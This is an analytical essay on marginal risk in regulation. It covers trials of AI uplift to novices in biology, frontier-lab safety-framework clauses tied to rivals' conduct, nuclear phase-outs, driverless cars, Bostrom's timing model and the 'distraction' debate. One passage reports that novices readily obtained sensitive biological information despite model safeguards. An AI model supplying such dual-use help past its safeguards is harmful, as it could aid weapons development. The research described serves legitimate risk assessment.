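Bommasani and colleagues thought the evidence that AI could help novices with weapons had grown since the veto. They cited OpenAI's April 2025 statement that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and a test on which one OpenAI model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists. Such a score measures how well a model answers questions. To estimate marginal risk, researchers need to compare what people can do with and without the model.

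### Trials with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of this kind. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that imitate the laboratory work of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

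Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the success rates is 0.79 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in an unplanned analysis, and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

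The trial was too small for its figures of 5.2 and 6.6 per cent to show that AI adds nothing. It is evidence against very large effects, at least for novices using mid-2025 models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because models and people's skill at using them are both improving. The trial also left out some obstacles a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

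A second study found a much larger effect on a different kind of task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four question sets that both groups answered, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

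This study's design is weaker in some respects. Forty-seven participants worked under one condition, but the other ten, who answered most of the question sets, alternated between using AI and working without it. Everyone knew whether they were using AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. Even so, an effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so people who learn to use them well might gain more. Most participants also reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

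The two results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues measured whether people could work out the right answer, while Hong and colleagues measured whether people could find out what to do and then physically do it. The second measure is closer to the harm a rule is meant to prevent, so it should count for more in an estimate of marginal risk. But it deserves less extra weight if a novice can hire someone to do the laboratory work or use automated equipment.

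Even a modest effect can matter when the harm is large. Suppose that without AI there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a novice starts an epidemic that kills a million people, which is 100 expected deaths a year. If AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, it adds 40 expected deaths a year. Across Hong and colleagues' range, the effect runs from 26 fewer expected deaths a year to 162 more. This calculation assumes that a result from laboratory tasks applies to a real attack, and that AI doesn't change how many people try. Both assumptions are doubtful, and the second could easily make the estimate too low.

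Trials like these seem to be scarcer for cyberattacks. OpenAI's conclusion about Astra concerns what the model can do, not how much it improves people's performance. If a model can carry out most of an attack by itself, the user's skill matters less, and it is more useful to compare the model with the tools and specialists that attackers can already get.

### When the baseline moves

Every release changes the baseline for the next one. Suppose a risk starts at 100 expected deaths a year, and each of ten releases adds 10 per cent to whatever the risk was before. The total becomes

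100 × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 259 deaths a year,

a rise of about 159 per cent. A regulator who compares each model only with the one before will see an increase of 10 per cent every time, and if 10 per cent is acceptable, will approve all ten.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends that companies or regulators first set a stable limit on the risk they will tolerate. If the limit in the example were 150 deaths, the fourth release would be acceptable because it would bring the total to 146. The fifth would exceed the limit by bringing the total to 161, even though it raises the total by the same percentage as the others.

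The total will stay close to 100 if better defences cut the risk by about 9 per cent after each release. A regulator who added up the ten increases and ignored the defences would then be far too strict.

The marginal comparison is valid for a decision about a single release. If people have already downloaded nine open models, blocking the tenth prevents about 24 deaths a year. But a law usually applies to a whole series of releases. If a legislature had acted before the first, it could have prevented up to 159 deaths a year, so using the figure for a single release would make the law look much less useful than it is.

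The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) has this problem because it sets safeguards for open models by comparing them with the most capable closed ones. Open models that exceed the closed frontier would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while those well below it would need only simplified evaluation and self-governance. This saves effort on models that add little risk. But the frontier is moving quickly, and an open model well below the best closed model of late 2026 may still be more capable than any model of 2024. The closed model also has safeguards that its developer can maintain, so an open model with the same abilities could be more dangerous. Adding a fixed limit to the comparison would address both problems.

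### When a rival goes first

AI companies also apply this reasoning to their own safeguards. By November 2025, at least twelve had published or announced frameworks for testing and controlling their most capable models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update to the earlier report. Many of the measures are voluntary, and some companies state in their frameworks what they may do if a competitor is less careful.

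OpenAI added such a clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Under the clause, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Its stated reason for this last condition, in the fuller text reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), was to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, so the clause may not last in this form.

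Anthropic made a broader change in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) had been a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk below acceptable levels. The company replaced this commitment with one list of measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do and another of measures it recommends for the whole industry. It does not promise to follow the second list if its rivals don't.

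The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allows the company to justify going ahead partly by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds itself, even if it thinks the risk from the whole industry is high. Anthropic must then publicly report how it compares with its competitors, the benefits of continuing and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the marginal argument is a major part of the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. The company also promises to say when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it commits to delaying development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

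The case for such clauses is that one company's restraint may achieve nothing. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. It said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. In terms of marginal risk, a safeguard prevents very little harm if it only sends dangerous users to a rival's model.

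Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause when it appeared. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought its change also broke its commitments, and some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that an advantage of the new reports is that Anthropic can use them to signal that the industry's risk is unacceptably high, even while it continues its own development. The signal will be useful only if somebody else acts on it.

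Assessing each product's added risk separately can miss harm that several products cause together. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and either model alone would raise expected deaths from 100 a year to 150, but having both would raise them no further. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would save nobody while the other's remained available. Yet if both withdrew their models, there would be 50 fewer expected deaths a year.

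OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival helps with this, because two companies can't both keep that promise while using each other as an excuse to weaken safeguards. But it doesn't help if a third company has hardly any safeguards, because both could then lower theirs to just above that level. Each company would also be judging its rivals' safeguards from outside, with a commercial interest in finding them weak.

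A government, by contrast, can make a rule for all the companies at once. The right baseline for that rule is a world in which none of them has the safeguard, and in the example the rule prevents up to 50 deaths a year. Anthropic says its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties oversaw all the relevant developers. The baseline would still include models from companies the government can't regulate, so a national rule might prevent fewer than 50 deaths, depending on how easily users could switch to those models.

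## When restricting the new thing enlarges the old harm

A new technology can also reduce total harm if people use it instead of something more dangerous. Restricting it then prolongs the old harm. The term s in the net-gain formula represents this effect.

Suppose a rule prevents D uses of the new thing a year, such as miles driven or units of electricity. Each use would have caused harm r_new, so the rule prevents D × r_new. In a fraction f of those cases people go back to the old thing, which causes harm r_old each time, so the rule also adds D × f × r_old to the existing harm. It increases total harm if

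f × r_old > r_new.

If the new thing is five times safer per use than the old one, restricting it causes net harm once more than a fifth of the prevented uses go back to the old one. The result depends on the old thing's danger per use, not its total toll.

Opponents of a rule therefore need evidence that people would go back to the old thing. They also need to show that the rule would delay the change, because D is close to zero for a rule that only makes companies report accidents. Even if a strict rule would do harm, a milder one may make the new thing safer without keeping people from using it.

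### Why the law is harder on new things

Huber's *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (1983) argued that American law systematically gets this wrong. Agencies usually regulate old hazards by setting standards, and companies carry on as before until an agency has enough evidence to make them change. New hazards are usually screened, so companies must get permission before they start. In 1983 the government set standards for coal-burning power stations but screened nuclear ones.

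The two procedures put the burden of proof on different parties. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that the workplace safety agency, OSHA, had to show that benzene posed a significant risk before it could tighten the limit. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could refuse a new food additive if nobody had proved it safe. Standards for old hazards also took more account of cost. The Court upheld a limit on cotton dust that OSHA expected to leave 15 per cent of textile workers with a lung disease, because a stricter one would have cost the industry too much. But if a new pesticide needed $20 million of tests and would earn only $19 million, its maker would never submit it, however safe it was.

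Huber thought the reason was political. People complain when they lose a product they already use but rarely miss one that never reached the shops, so legislators assume that keeping new products out does little harm. They also assume that new products add to existing risks, when most replace older products. The FDA could not approve the sweetener aspartame merely because it was safer than saccharin. When it banned a plastic bottle that leached small amounts of a carcinogen, it had no legal power to consider glass bottles, which had injured tens of thousands of Americans a year by exploding. Huber wanted a single agency for each group of substitutes, such as all sources of electricity, so that it could compare them.

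The law professor Cass Sunstein included the same problem in *Paradoxes of the Regulatory State* (1990), a list of self-defeating regulatory strategies. Strict pollution limits on new cars, for example, make those cars more expensive, so people keep older, dirtier cars longer.

Huber's proposal to compare substitutes is sensible, but he also claimed that new technologies are "almost uniformly safer" than the ones they replace. Nobody can know that about a particular product in advance. In the late 1950s, companies sold the sedative thalidomide as a safer substitute for barbiturates, which killed people who overdosed. It did replace them and was safer in an overdose, but it also caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The FDA's screening kept it off the American market. An agency that compared the two drugs only on the known danger of overdose would have approved it.

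It is also unclear how often safety rules backfire in this way. Regulation's *Redistributing Risk* (1985) took up Huber's point about substitutes, but acknowledged that nobody knew how common such shifts in risk were, and that many safety measures, perhaps most, worked without conspicuously shifting risk.

### Looking for side effects

*Risk vs. Risk* (1995), edited by John Graham and the law professor Jonathan Wiener, is the standard work on these side effects. Graham and Wiener call the danger a rule is meant to reduce the "target risk" and any danger it increases a "countervailing risk". Esty's review, *What's the Risk in Risk?*, describes the book's four types of trade-off.

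| | Same people affected | Different people affected |
|---|---|---|
| **Same kind of harm** | Risk offset | Risk transfer |
| **Different kind of harm** | Risk substitution | Risk transformation |

Putting less chlorine in drinking water is a risk substitution, since the same people get a lower risk of cancer and a higher risk of infectious disease. The book's analysis found that the added infections would probably outweigh the reduction in cancer. If a well-organized town keeps out an incinerator and a poorer town gets it, that is a risk transfer. The total risk may not change, but the people in the poorer town have a complaint that a count of deaths would not reflect.

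Graham and Wiener think regulators overlook countervailing risks mainly because those risks often fall on scattered groups or on people outside the agency's remit. They mainly advise policymakers to treat the "whole patient". Esty found this advice too abstract to be useful and preferred Breyer's small central group of experts.

A better design may also remove the trade-off. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, gives official figures for airbags in American cars. Driver's-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 people and killed 32 children. Weaker airbags would kill fewer children but save fewer adults. A "smart" airbag that adjusted to the passenger could do better on both counts.

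Wiener also warns that people exaggerate some trade-offs. Cleaning up a toxic waste site can kill workers, for instance, but those workers would have faced some danger in other jobs, so only the added danger counts against the clean-up. He is almost sure that three decades of risk regulation did more good than harm overall.

Rascoff and Revesz (2002) make a more basic criticism in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*: analysts look for a rule's harmful side effects and ignore the helpful ones, which biases their results against regulation. A limit on carbon dioxide from power stations, for instance, may also reduce soot. This is a good criticism of how analysts use the method, but the remedy is to count both kinds of side effect.

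### Nuclear power and coal

Germany's decision to close its nuclear power stations is probably the best-measured example. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the German government shut eight of its seventeen reactors almost at once, and two more by 2017. It wanted to prevent a rare catastrophe, and the old harm was air pollution from fossil fuels.

In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) estimated what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from 2010 to 2017, including electricity demand, weather and fuel prices, to predict how much each power station would produce. They ran it with and without the closures. On average, the closures removed 53.2 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal supplied an extra 28.5 terawatt-hours, net imports 10.2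 and gas 8.3, and most of the rest came from lignite, a dirtier kind of coal.

They estimated deaths by combining the extra fuel burned at each station with its recorded emissions and earlier research on the health effects of such pollution. They found more than 1,100 additional deaths a year, which they valued at $8.7 billion. As a check, they used readings from pollution monitors near the stations, which gave a cost of $4.3 billion, or roughly 540 deaths at the same value per life. They prefer the higher figure because the second method covers fewer pollutants and counts only people living within 20 kilometres of a station.

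The 2020 estimate of the total, including climate damage and higher production costs, was about $12 billion a year. The published version of the study (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) lowered this to between €3 billion and €8 billion, still mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by the pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet, gives a higher estimate, attributing 24,000 premature deaths to the phase-out. If that covers the fifteen years since 2011, it is about 1,600 a year.

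Only the deaths that the phase-out adds count against it. Jarvis and colleagues estimate the total cost of deaths from fossil-fuel pollution in Germany at about $65 billion a year, which equals more than 8,000 deaths at the value they assign to a life. Using that total to argue against the closures would overstate the harm they cause about sevenfold.

The closures would have saved lives only if the expected deaths from a nuclear accident exceeded the 1,100 a year from pollution. For that, the closed reactors would need to have had more than an 11 per cent chance each year of causing an accident that killed 10,000 people, or more than a 1.1 per cent chance of causing one that killed 100,000. Using the lower estimate of pollution deaths halves both percentages. Estimates of the eventual death toll from Chernobyl, the worst accident so far, mostly run from about 4,000 to tens of thousands, so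 the closures very probably caused more deaths than they prevented. An accident would also force people from their homes and make land unusable, but Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident for the phase-out to look worthwhile.

The main objection is that Germany might have built fewer wind and solar farms without the closures, since it raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 30 to 35 per cent after deciding to close the reactors. Jarvis and colleagues tested this by assuming that renewables would otherwise have produced 30 terawatt-hours less by 2017. According to *Out of phase*, emLab's summary of the research, coal and imports still filled most of the gap left by the reactors, even allowing for faster growth in renewables, and the effects lasted through 2019.

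Another difficulty is that the study compares closing reactors with keeping them open, although an earlier government had already negotiated a phase-out by 2022. Angela Merkel's government postponed that phase-out and then largely restored it in 2011, so the 2011 decision changed much less when compared with the earlier plan.

Germany could also have closed its coal-fired stations first, or required better filters on them. The deaths are therefore a strong argument against closing reactors while coal was still the main replacement. They aren't an argument against a rule that makes a reactor safer without shutting it down, unless the rule costs so much that the owner closes the reactor.

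Japan also shut down its reactors after Fukushima, and some of the harm came from higher electricity prices. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found in 2019 that the higher prices led people to use less electricity, and that more people died in very cold weather as a result. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities with 28 per cent of Japan's population, and argued that stopping the reactors had killed more people than the accident. The estimate leaves out pollution from the fuels that replaced nuclear power, so the full toll may have been higher. But deaths from cold homes are easier to prevent without restarting reactors, because a government can help people pay for heating.

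### Automated cars and human drivers

About 40,000 people a year die on American roads, mostly because drivers make mistakes. If automated cars are safer, a rule that keeps them off the road may lead to more deaths. Most of the evidence on their safety comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities.

In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, and 92 per cent fewer that injured a pedestrian. By September 2025, when the company had reached 127 million miles, its figures showed roughly 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 80 per cent fewer with any injury.

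Researchers have to adjust the crash data for human drivers before comparing them with Waymo, because Waymo must report even minor collisions, while human drivers often don't call the police. They start with police records and add an estimate of unreported crashes, which include about a third of all crashes with injuries. They leave out motorways, where Waymo carried few passengers in those years, and give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Crashes in which an airbag inflates are a useful check because counts of them depend less on differences in reporting, and Waymo has far fewer of those too. In 2024 the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles and found 92 per cent fewer injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers.

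A regulator considering a ban needs to know who would be driving otherwise. Some of those drivers would be drunk or tired, and others would be professional taxi drivers. Some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus, which is much safer than a car, or stayed at home. Critics sometimes say that the fair comparison is with sober, attentive people in new cars, but that is a better test of whether the software drives better than a careful person than of what a ban would do. With 80 per cent fewer injuries per mile, a ban would still cause more injuries than it prevented if more than a fifth of the miles went back to ordinary human drivers.

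Deaths are harder to measure. Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have caused only one or two in the 127 million miles that Waymo had covered. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was safer than human drivers. Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes, but a death can count in the statistics and still be little evidence of how safe the software is. In San Francisco in January 2025, for example, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo.

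Serious injuries are a reasonable substitute for deaths as long as the same kinds of crash cause both. They are less informative about a fault that affects every car at once, such as a bad software update, because a fleet may drive for years before such a fault occurs.

Rules on automated cars differ greatly in how much they delay deployment. Since 2021 the federal road safety agency has required companies to report crashes. This requirement keeps hardly any cars off the road and supplies much of the evidence above. A rule that every car must have a human behind the wheel removes most of the commercial reason to run a driverless service.

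California's suspension of Cruise's driverless taxis in October 2023 lies in between. A human driver had knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. Regulators said the company had not been open with them about the dragging. Cruise never recovered, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. But Waymo continued to expand, so the suspension probably did little to slow the replacement of human drivers. A company that hides what happened in a crash also makes it harder to find out whether its cars are safer than human drivers.

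The argument is much stronger against a rule that keeps all automated cars off the road until they are nearly perfect. In 2017 Kalra and David Groves modelled hundreds of possible futures and compared allowing the cars once they were 10 per cent safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. Waiting never saved lives over the long term, and in some futures it led to hundreds of thousands more deaths. The main reason to doubt this result is that the model assumed the public would not turn against the technology after early crashes.

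### The lives that advanced AI might save

The largest claim of this kind is that slowing AI will kill people it could have saved from disease and old age. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen calls deaths that a suppressed AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has long warned about the dangers of AI, gave the argument a mathematical form in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now alive will die without some major advance in medicine.

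In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, it cures ageing and disease, and people then die only at the rate of healthy young adults today, which gives them about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a probability p of disaster, developing it increases life expectancy if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any p below about 97 per cent.

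This result depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people 80 years instead of 40, the highest acceptable probability would be 50 per cent. With 50 years instead of 40, it would be 20 per cent. People may value their thousandth year less than their next one, and Bostrom's fuller models account for that, for a better quality of life, and for a preference for benefits that come sooner. In those models, accepting a high risk is still often the better choice.

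But the 97 per cent comes from comparing superintelligence now with no superintelligence ever, and most proposed rules would only delay it. About 60 million people, or 0.75 per cent of the 8 billion alive, die each year. If superintelligence would have saved nearly all of them, a year's delay would lead to up to 60 million more deaths. Reducing the probability of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation. On these rough figures, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers that probability by more than 0.75 percentage points, or by somewhat less if there is a substantial chance that the technology will kill everyone anyway.

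We don't know whether a year of safety research would achieve that much. Bostrom's fuller models assume that safety improves with time, so waiting is worthwhile until that progress slows. For many of the parameter values he tries, the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. The paper is therefore an argument against a long or indefinite halt, but it gives some support to a short delay at the right moment.

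Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are already alive. If future generations count equally, the answer changes completely, as he argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He calculated that, for a utilitarian, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Readers who reject that figure may still give some weight to the people who would never be born, and even a small weight favours more caution.

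The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient can refuse an operation, but a few companies would be taking this risk on behalf of everyone, including healthy children with many decades to live. Hansson's objection to adding up risks across people applies especially strongly here. But people who are already dying have much less to lose from an early attempt, and Bostrom finds that giving extra weight to the worst off favours moving sooner.

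It is also uncertain how much of the medical benefit depends on superintelligence. Less capable systems already help researchers design drugs, and a limit on the most powerful general models could exempt them. If those general models do the best medical research, the limit would prevent more of the benefit. New treatments still need trials in people, though, and if hospitals can't run trials any faster, faster discovery will mainly increase the number of treatments waiting for trials.

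Someone who opposes a particular rule on these grounds has to estimate how long it would delay the treatments. Three months of safety testing before each release does not delay a cure by three months if developers train the next model during the testing. Even if it did, the testing would be worthwhile, on the same rough figures, if it lowered the probability of extinction by about 0.19 percentage points.

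## Whether attention to one risk is taken from another

People who call talk of AI catastrophe a distraction assume the displacement share (d in the net-gain formula) is high, meaning that most of the effort spent on Y is taken from X. Their opponents usually assume it is close to zero. Until late 2023, hardly anyone on either side had looked for evidence.

### Four resources

The displacement share can differ for public attention, money, agency staff and legislators' time. A resource is fungible between two problems if people can easily move it from one to the other. A foundation's unrestricted money is highly fungible, but the time of an investigator who handles discrimination complaints is much less so, because she probably can't test whether a model helps people make a virus.

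Take the rule from the net-gain examples again, which prevents 20 expected deaths a year and needs effort that could prevent 50 on X.

| Resource | Deaths prevented if all of it went to X | Displacement share | Deaths no longer prevented on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators' time | 10 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Agency staff | 30 | 0.2 | 6 |
| Private grants | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 50 | 0.24 | 12 |

The rule is worth having because it has a net gain of 8. But someone who saw legislators drop their work on X and applied the legislators' share of 0.6 to all the effort would count 30 deaths against the rule and reject it. Someone who looked only at the grants would count no deaths against the rule and greatly overestimate its net gain.

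The share can also be negative if concern about Y leads people to do more about X. At −0.1, this rule would prevent another 5 deaths from X.

### Substitutes and complements

Economists call two goods substitutes if having more of one makes people want less of the other, and complements if it makes them want more. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, applied this distinction to worries in *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* (2021), his follow-up to the post about Acemoglu.

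Alexander made up arguments with the same form as the one about AI to see whether they sounded reasonable. One was that people should stop worrying about police brutality and worry about police who fake evidence. This sounds absurd because the two concerns reinforce each other, since someone who has learned about one kind of police abuse is readier to believe in another. A second was that people should forget about pandemic preparedness because so many patients are dying of ordinary diseases such as pneumonia. This closely resembles the argument about AI, which also sets a speculative disaster against a present harm, yet Alexander thought nobody would ever make it. He doubted that near-term and long-term AI risk compete for attention when other pairs of concerns don't.

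But people do make the second argument, as they did when they compared the coronavirus with flu, so AI isn't a special case. How odd an argument sounds is also poor evidence about displacement. Alexander's model is more useful than his test cases because it treats the sign of d as something to find out.

Alexander thought the argument might work better for money, when somebody controls a fixed budget for one subject. A disability charity, for example, may have to choose between research on cures and support for disabled people. But in 2021, he wrote, money for long-term AI risk came from donors such as the Long-Term Future Fund, which would otherwise have spent it on nuclear war, pandemics or other threats to humanity. That makes the displacement share of this money roughly zero for biased algorithms, but it could be high for work on pandemics, so the share depends on which existing harm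 the critic has in mind. Alexander's point doesn't cover public money, which a government can move between programmes.

The argument that risks compete for attention starts from the fact that attention is finite. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), by Richards, Agüera y Arcas (a vice president at Google) and colleagues, gives the fullest account of how one concern might push out another. People take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so public discussion gathers around a few subjects. Academics can't study every risk, and "Governments only pass a certain number of laws each year". All of this is true, but it shows only that time spent on extinction is taken from something else, possibly tax policy or football rather than another risk.

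Richards and colleagues also argue that giving priority to extinction may impair work on known harms, while giving priority to known harms does not impair work on extinction. One of their reasons is that rules written for hypothetical systems may fit present problems badly. Limits on publishing open models, for example, might make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. That would be a side effect of the rule (s in the formula), not a result of finite attention. They also accept that some research on extinction has immediate uses, such as detecting when a model manipulates people, which weakens the asymmetry they claim.

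### The Distraction Argument

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct what they call the Distraction Argument with two premises. The first is that talk of extinction has four effects, and the second is that these effects distract from the harms AI causes today. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it and whether it would distract anyone.

| Claimed effect | Does it exist? | Does talk of extinction cause it? | Would it distract? |
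|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes: funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence; the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not established; more investment could help with both kinds of risk |
| Technology executives dominate debate and ask to regulate themselves | Partly; academics and campaigners are prominent too | Probably not; executives already had power, and in other industries they played risks down | It could, but companies in many industries lobby this way |
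| Companies frame discussion around the future | Limited evidence; they also react to present failures that hurt their brands | Doubtful; OpenAI allegedly used contracts to stop staff from raising risks with regulators | To some extent, if they also play down present harms |
| Politicians write bills about the future | Mostly not; California has passed laws on deepfakes | No; Governor Newsom vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | In principle |

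They also reject the second premise as stated, because attention to one risk can increase attention to others. But they accept that some trade-offs are real. For instance, a person worried about bias may want developers to clean their training data, which a person worried about extinction may consider useless. Overall, they conclude that the argument is largely unsupported.

Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training. The institute therefore has a stake in this conclusion, though readers can check the reasons themselves.

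Two of the reasons are weaker than the others. Newsom vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk, but California's legislators had already spent much of a session on it. Newer figures also lend some support to the claim about executives. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), industry's share of the witnesses at congressional hearings on AI rose from 13 per cent in 2017 to 37 per cent in 2025, which made it the largest group, while the academic share fell to 15 per cent. This may have nothing to do with talk of extinction, since Congress would want to hear from such a valuable industry anyway. The number of witnesses also grew from 5 to 102, so the attention Congress gives to AI is far from fixed.

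### Searches, followers and grants

Much of the evidence that Swoboda and colleagues rely on comes from Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and describes himself as closer to the people who worry about catastrophe. In late 2023 he looked at what had happened since warnings of extinction became prominent that spring, using five kinds of evidence: new policies, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants, and the parallel with environmentalism.

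Policies gave mixed evidence of crowding out. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four round tables on risks were about catastrophic ones. Grunewald counted the summit's focus as some evidence of crowding out, but thought it natural for an international meeting to concentrate on global dangers.

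For searches, he used data from January 2022 onwards and a simple causal model in which general interest in AI drives interest in both extinction and present harms. He estimated how searches about extinction affected searches about other subjects, controlling for that general interest.

| Search subject | Change when interest in extinction rises by one standard deviation | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
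| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 |

The changes are also in standard deviations, and 0.3 is modest, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 62nd. The copyright result is the clearest sign of displacement, but searches for copyright still rose by 1.3 standard deviations over the period, so at most they rose less than they otherwise would have. The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, seems to have gained from the interest in extinction. Well-known critics of present harms also gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before.

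Foundations did not cut their grants. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the League $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's yearly support for Gebru's research institute rose from about $330,000 to $550,000. In November 2023 ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

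The comparison with environmentalism did little to settle whether attention to one risk is taken from another. Rich countries mostly turned to climate change after they had reduced air pollution, and poor countries never stopped worrying about it. This weakens the argument that climate change has taken attention from air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of the world's deaths.

Grunewald called each strand of evidence weak on its own. His causal model leaves out other things that probably affect searches, and foundations can take more than a few months to change their priorities. He also came to think the question mattered little, because people who agreed on the size of the risks would no longer disagree about distraction. This is only partly right, because two people can agree that Y is ten times larger than X and still need to know whether a bill on Y would delay a bill on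 X.

The delay in grant-making is less of a worry now. In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, committed $500 million over five years to Humanity AI, a programme on AI's effects on democracy, work, education, culture and security. This rules out a collapse in funding for work on present harms, but it can't show whether the foundations would have given more if nobody had talked about extinction.

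### What headlines do to people's concerns

The best evidence on public attention comes from experiments. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reported three online studies with 10,800 people in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

In each study, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate dangers, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the writing consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

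As intended, the headlines about extinction raised people's belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after headlines about extinction | Adjusted p-value |
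|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
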